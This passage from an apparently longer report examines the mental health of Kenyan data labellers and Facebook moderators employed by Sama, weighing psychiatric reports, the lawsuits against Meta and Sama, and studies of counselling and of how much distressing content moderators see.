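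Workers told Fairwork that compulsory activities, including wellness sessions, could fall outside their paid hours. Sama responded by changing its overtime policy to count the sessions as working time. It also began setting daily targets automatically from the team's average performance. Both changes address problems like the one Perrigo's witnesses described, in which counselling competed with the target. If Sama had solved that problem in 2021, it's odd that workers were still raising a version of it several years later.

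Sama showed that it provided private health insurance for workers on fixed-term contracts, but not for those on casual ones. The four petitioners say that Sama hired them on temporary contracts but don't say which kind, so some of the OpenAI labellers may not have been able to claim the cost of seeing a psychiatrist.

Neither assessment can show what happened on the OpenAI project. Fairwork first visited more than a year after the labelling stopped, when Sama had stopped all content moderation, so the researchers could not watch anyone do that kind of work. Some of the former employees they interviewed may have been on the project, but Fairwork does not say so, and it did not aim for a representative sample in either round. Sama had also changed some of its policies by then, so the support that Fairwork credited in 2023 may not have existed in 2021. The failings it found may have developed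 later or affected different teams.

The assessments are better evidence of how Sama worked in general. In 2025 Sama had a policy protecting workers' right to organise, but workers told Fairwork they were afraid to exercise that right. Similarly, a labeller in early 2022 could have been entitled to individual counselling but repeatedly refused it by a manager.

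## Evidence on moderators' mental health in Kenya and on what counselling can do

Nobody has published a clinical assessment of the ChatGPT labellers, but a psychiatrist has examined a much larger group of former Sama workers, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi between 2019 and 2023. They are suing Sama and Meta, Facebook's parent company.

### The psychiatric reports on Facebook moderators

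Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, assessed 144 of the 185 claimants. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that all 144 had volunteered and that Kanyanya classed 81% of them as having severe PTSD. Their lawyers filed his reports with Nairobi's employment and labour relations court on 4 December 2024.

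The Standard reports that Kanyanya also diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder and major depression, and that at least 40 moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medicines such as sleeping pills. He concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause. His affidavit, quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, describes many of them as "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. Four had developed a fear of clustered small holes after seeing decomposing bodies. Kairu's fear of sharp objects similarly corresponds to the violent passages he labelled.

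The moderators who felt worst may have been the most willing to be examined, but that can explain only part of the result. Kanyanya found severe PTSD in 81% of the 144 people examined, or about 117. Even if none of the 41 claimants who were not examined had severe PTSD, 63% of all claimants did. Foxglove, which supports this case too, says Sama made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. If those 260 included every claimant, at least 45% of the hub's moderators had severe PTSD.

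This arithmetic accounts for people missing from the sample, but not for possible errors in the diagnoses. The claimants had a financial reason to report severe symptoms, though that is no evidence that they exaggerated. Neither Stockwell nor The Standard names the interview or questionnaire that Kanyanya used. He had no comparison group, and nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job. They had also lost their jobs by the time he saw them, and Nothias notes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that many had lost their work permits too. Those losses could explain a good deal of depression and anxiety, but not flashbacks to posts they had reviewed.

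Foxglove's co-director, Martha Dark, went further than the reports when she told CNN that the job had traumatised "100 percent of hundreds of former moderators tested for PTSD". Kanyanya examined 144 people and found severe PTSD in 81% of them. The others may have had milder PTSD, but "hundreds" overstates the number examined.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found that the method of diagnosis can change the result a great deal. The researchers gave a PTSD questionnaire to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They gave the same questionnaire to 19 moderators in the Seattle area and to 26 data labellers and technical support workers there, who did not expect to see disturbing material. Trained interviewers then assessed everyone in the Seattle groups. The table compares the study's results with Kanyanya's.

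| Group | Method | Share with PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| 144 former Facebook moderators, Nairobi | Psychiatrist's assessment | 81% (severe cases only) |
| 166 moderators, four countries | Questionnaire | 25.9% |
| 19 moderators, Seattle | Questionnaire | 26.3% |
| The same 19 moderators | Clinical interview | 5.3% (one person) |
| 26 labellers and support workers, Seattle | Questionnaire | 15.4% |
| The same 26 workers | Clinical interview | 0% |

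The questionnaire produced five probable cases among the Seattle moderators, and the interviewers confirmed only one. The true number of cases in Nairobi could be well below 117 if Kanyanya relied on a questionnaire, but his figure is much more credible if he interviewed each person at length.

More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and they spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on distressing material, so their results do not show that moderators in Nairobi were mostly fine. Even in this well-paid group, the interviewers found more PTSD symptoms than among the labellers and support workers they were compared with. The moderators' average score was low, at 5.6 on a scale of 0 to 80, but the comparison group's was 0.04. Three of the 19 moderators, and nobody in the comparison group, had a current mood disorder such as depression.

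### The companies' replies and the state of the case

Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the lawsuit. It told CNN that it takes the support of moderators seriously and that its contracts with outsourcing firms set out expectations about counselling, training and pay. It also said moderators could blur graphic content or view it in black and white. Sama did not respond to CNN, or to The Standard in 2026.

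Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, cite studies in which blurring and filters reduced negative feelings without making the work less efficient. But the Nairobi moderators say they had 70 seconds for each item, later cut to 50. That may be too little time to start with a blurred image and then look again.

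Meta spent much of the case arguing that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, filed the first suit in May 2022, and 183 others (185 in later reports) filed a second in March 2023. That June a judge ordered Meta to provide the moderators with "medical, psychiatric, and psychological care" while the case continued, as Nothias recounts. Mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases could proceed in Kenya.

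The two cases against Meta have moved slowly since. A judge was due to rule on both on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings, delaying the trial (Capital News, *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*, 2026). On 17 November, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, still treated Meta's responsibility for the moderators as an open question. Meta's lawyers cannot cross-examine Kanyanya about his methods until there is a trial.

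Sources disagree on how many moderators are suing for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). The Standard reports almost 190, while Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports 30. The Standard may have combined two cases.

Sama is closing. In April 2026 it said that more than 1,000 workers would lose their jobs because Meta had ended a contract (AP, *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers*, 2026). On 9 November, Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, revealed a letter to creditors stating that the company was winding down and selling its assets. The moderators may now find it harder to collect damages from Sama, which makes Meta's liability more important. The counselling records and target sheets that might settle Mathenge's dispute with the company could also disappear.

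### Where the complaint about counselling recurs

Some Facebook moderators told the Associated Press that they watched horrific content for eight hours a day and that Sama did little to ensure they were offered professional counselling for trauma, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Appellate court rules that Meta can be sued in Kenya*. Motaung's suit alleges inadequate mental health support. The Standard reports that moderators turned to religion for comfort, as Korodi did when his dreams woke him.

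Workers on two Sama projects for different clients describe a similar failing, which makes it less likely that Mathenge's team was just unlucky with one counsellor. The two groups are not fully independent, though, since Foxglove supported both and both had an interest in criticising Sama. Their complaints also differ somewhat. The moderators mainly say that Sama did too little about trauma, whereas Mathenge says that the counsellor was unprofessional and the wellness department non-committal. Okinyi's complaint is the closest to the moderators', because his sessions did not address what he had been reading.

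Other Kenyan testimony is more about harm than counselling. Hellerstein's (2023) *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* follows moderators for TikTok, Meta and ChatGPT who want technology companies to answer for the harm their work causes people. One of them, a former university science teacher whom she calls Wabe, had moderated Facebook for only a few weeks when he saw his friends' faces in the shadows.

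By 2026 campaigners were asking for changes to the whole outsourcing industry that better counselling alone would not bring. Ngugi reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group that studies technology companies in Africa, wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation. Nabiswa's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they call exploitative.

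Some moderators elsewhere value the support they get. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry. The company had designed its wellbeing service for moderators. About 61% said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Only 18% said its staff did not understand the pressure of their job.

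### Whether more exposure means more distress

Spence and DeMarco asked the moderators how often they saw content they found distressing and measured their distress on a scale of 0 to 40. Those who saw such content every day scored about 4.5 points higher than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and about 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On a secondary trauma scale of 17 to 85, the differences were nearly nine points.

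These differences are sizeable compared with the average distress score of 10.7. But each person answered the survey only once, and the measure of exposure depended on what they found distressing. Some of the association could therefore arise because people who are already anxious or depressed are upset by posts that a colleague would forget, and so report more exposure.

Gauthier and colleagues used a less subjective measure, the number of hours a day spent on potentially distressing content, and found almost no relationship. Among the international moderators who had experienced trauma, an increase of one standard deviation in hours (a typical difference between people) was associated with only 0.09 of a standard deviation more PTSD symptoms, which could easily be due to chance.

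The result may depend on how little the hours varied. Most of these moderators spent about four hours or less a day on distressing material, perhaps because employers had capped it, so the study could not show what happens at eight or nine hours. The labellers in Nairobi describe whole shifts of it. Gauthier and colleagues say the relationship could be stronger at longer hours, and they still recommend daily limits. A limit seems sensible, but neither survey tested one by cutting some workers' exposure and comparing them with others.

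### What support at work can do

People who used the wellbeing service in Spence and DeMarco's survey were no less distressed than people who didn't, but they had slightly fewer symptoms of secondary trauma. The finding on distress is weak evidence against counselling, because people usually seek help when they feel bad, so a service could help all its users and still leave them no better off than colleagues who never needed it.

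Concern about confidentiality was more strongly associated with distress. About 31% of the moderators were at least somewhat concerned that the service might not be confidential, and they reported more distress and secondary trauma. Distress may have made some of them less trusting, but the finding is relevant to Sama, where workers told Fairwork that they could lose their jobs for complaining. An employee who fears that a counsellor will talk to a manager has good reason to discuss only plans for the future.

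Some moderators avoid counselling for reasons unrelated to their employer. *When Testing AI Tests Us* reviews interviews in which moderators said they did not want to revisit the material, or were afraid of traumatising the therapist by describing it. Some of Sama's workers may have stayed away for similar reasons. The paper also cites an earlier study by Spence and colleagues, in which talking to colleagues was associated with less distress but using mental health services was not. On that evidence, the calls on which Mathenge's team talked about the disturbing material they had seen that day probably did more good than harm, although people who are coping well may find it easier to talk.

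Savio and colleagues, who all work for the outsourcing company TaskUs, studied a more ambitious kind of support there. TaskUs offered its moderators regular sessions on skills such as calming the nervous system and managing negative thoughts. Licensed professionals and trained coaches ran the sessions during paid time, and 80% to 90% of staff attended. Average secondary traumatic stress, on a scale of 10 to 50, was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 about a year later.

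The steady average is encouraging but does not show that the sessions worked. There was no comparison group, so the moderators might have been equally stable without counselling. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological suitability, and only 131 of the 311 participants had results at the last stage. Any who left because the job was making them ill would be missing from the final figures.

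The attendance figure is still useful, because it shows that most people at TaskUs went to counselling when the company gave them paid time for it. The labellers who spoke to Perrigo said that pressure to be productive kept them from going. Sama's offer of therapists at any time would have helped more if the company had also given workers paid time to see them.

### Wellness support and trauma treatment

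The TaskUs sessions are wellness support. They are for everyone on a team, including people who are well, and are meant to keep stress from turning into illness. Breaks, relaxation exercises and friendly talks about how the job is going have the same purpose. Treatment is for people who are already ill. A clinician has to diagnose the patient's condition, such as PTSD or depression, and then treat it, usually over several sessions.

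In cognitive processing therapy, an established treatment for PTSD, patients examine the beliefs that trauma has left them with, such as that nobody can be trusted. Okinyi, who began to suspect the people around him, might have benefited from it. A half-hour conversation about his day could not have served the same purpose, however kind or well qualified the counsellor was.

Gauthier and colleagues offer some support for working on beliefs. Frequent negative thoughts were the strongest predictor of PTSD and depression among everything they measured. In the Seattle groups, these thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later. This is partly circular, because thinking "I'm a loser" is close to being a symptom of depression. But the thoughts could still be an early warning, and a counsellor who asked about them would learn more than one who asked only about work.

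Licensed therapists can provide either wellness support or treatment, so Sama's statement that its therapists were licensed does not show which the labellers received. The sessions that Mathenge and Okinyi describe sound like wellness support. That might have been enough for a tired labeller, but someone with nightmares who could no longer bear to be near a child needed an assessment and probably treatment.

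### Reading text for five months

The surveys by Spence and DeMarco and by Gauthier and colleagues both include people who moderate text, but neither reports the effects of text separately, so they cannot show whether it does as much harm as video. Video probably does more harm per item, since viewers see and hear the event instead of having to imagine it.

The effect of text may depend on how readily a person pictures things. In the international group, moderators who used mental imagery more in everyday life had somewhat worse PTSD symptoms. The pattern was unclear in the smaller Seattle sample, and Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether it was stronger for text.

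Text is also harder to soften than images, because moderators can often tell what a blurred photograph shows but can't read a blurred sentence. *HateBuffer* (2025) tests software that modifies hateful comments before moderators see them. Such software would have been of limited use in Nairobi, where the correct label could depend on details such as a character's age or whether someone consented.

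It is hard to say whether reading can cause PTSD in the strict sense. The standard American diagnostic manual counts repeated exposure at work to disturbing details of traumatic events as a possible cause, and gives the example of police officers who hear details of child abuse, so images are not essential. But the definition seems to assume that the events happened, and some of OpenAI's passages were fiction or were written by AI systems. A clinician might hesitate to diagnose PTSD in someone who had read only invented stories, even if that person had the same nightmares. Labellers often could not have known which passages were real, however, and a diagnosis of depression or anxiety does not require a traumatic event.

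The team also had less time to become ill, since its project lasted five months, whereas some Facebook moderators may have worked for as long as four years. Harm is still plausible, because Wabe's experience began within weeks and the labellers read the material for much more of each day than the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' study. But it would be a mistake to apply Kanyanya's 81% to the labellers. He examined people who had watched killings and sexual violence on video, and neither his reports nor the surveys give a rate for people who read about such things for five months.
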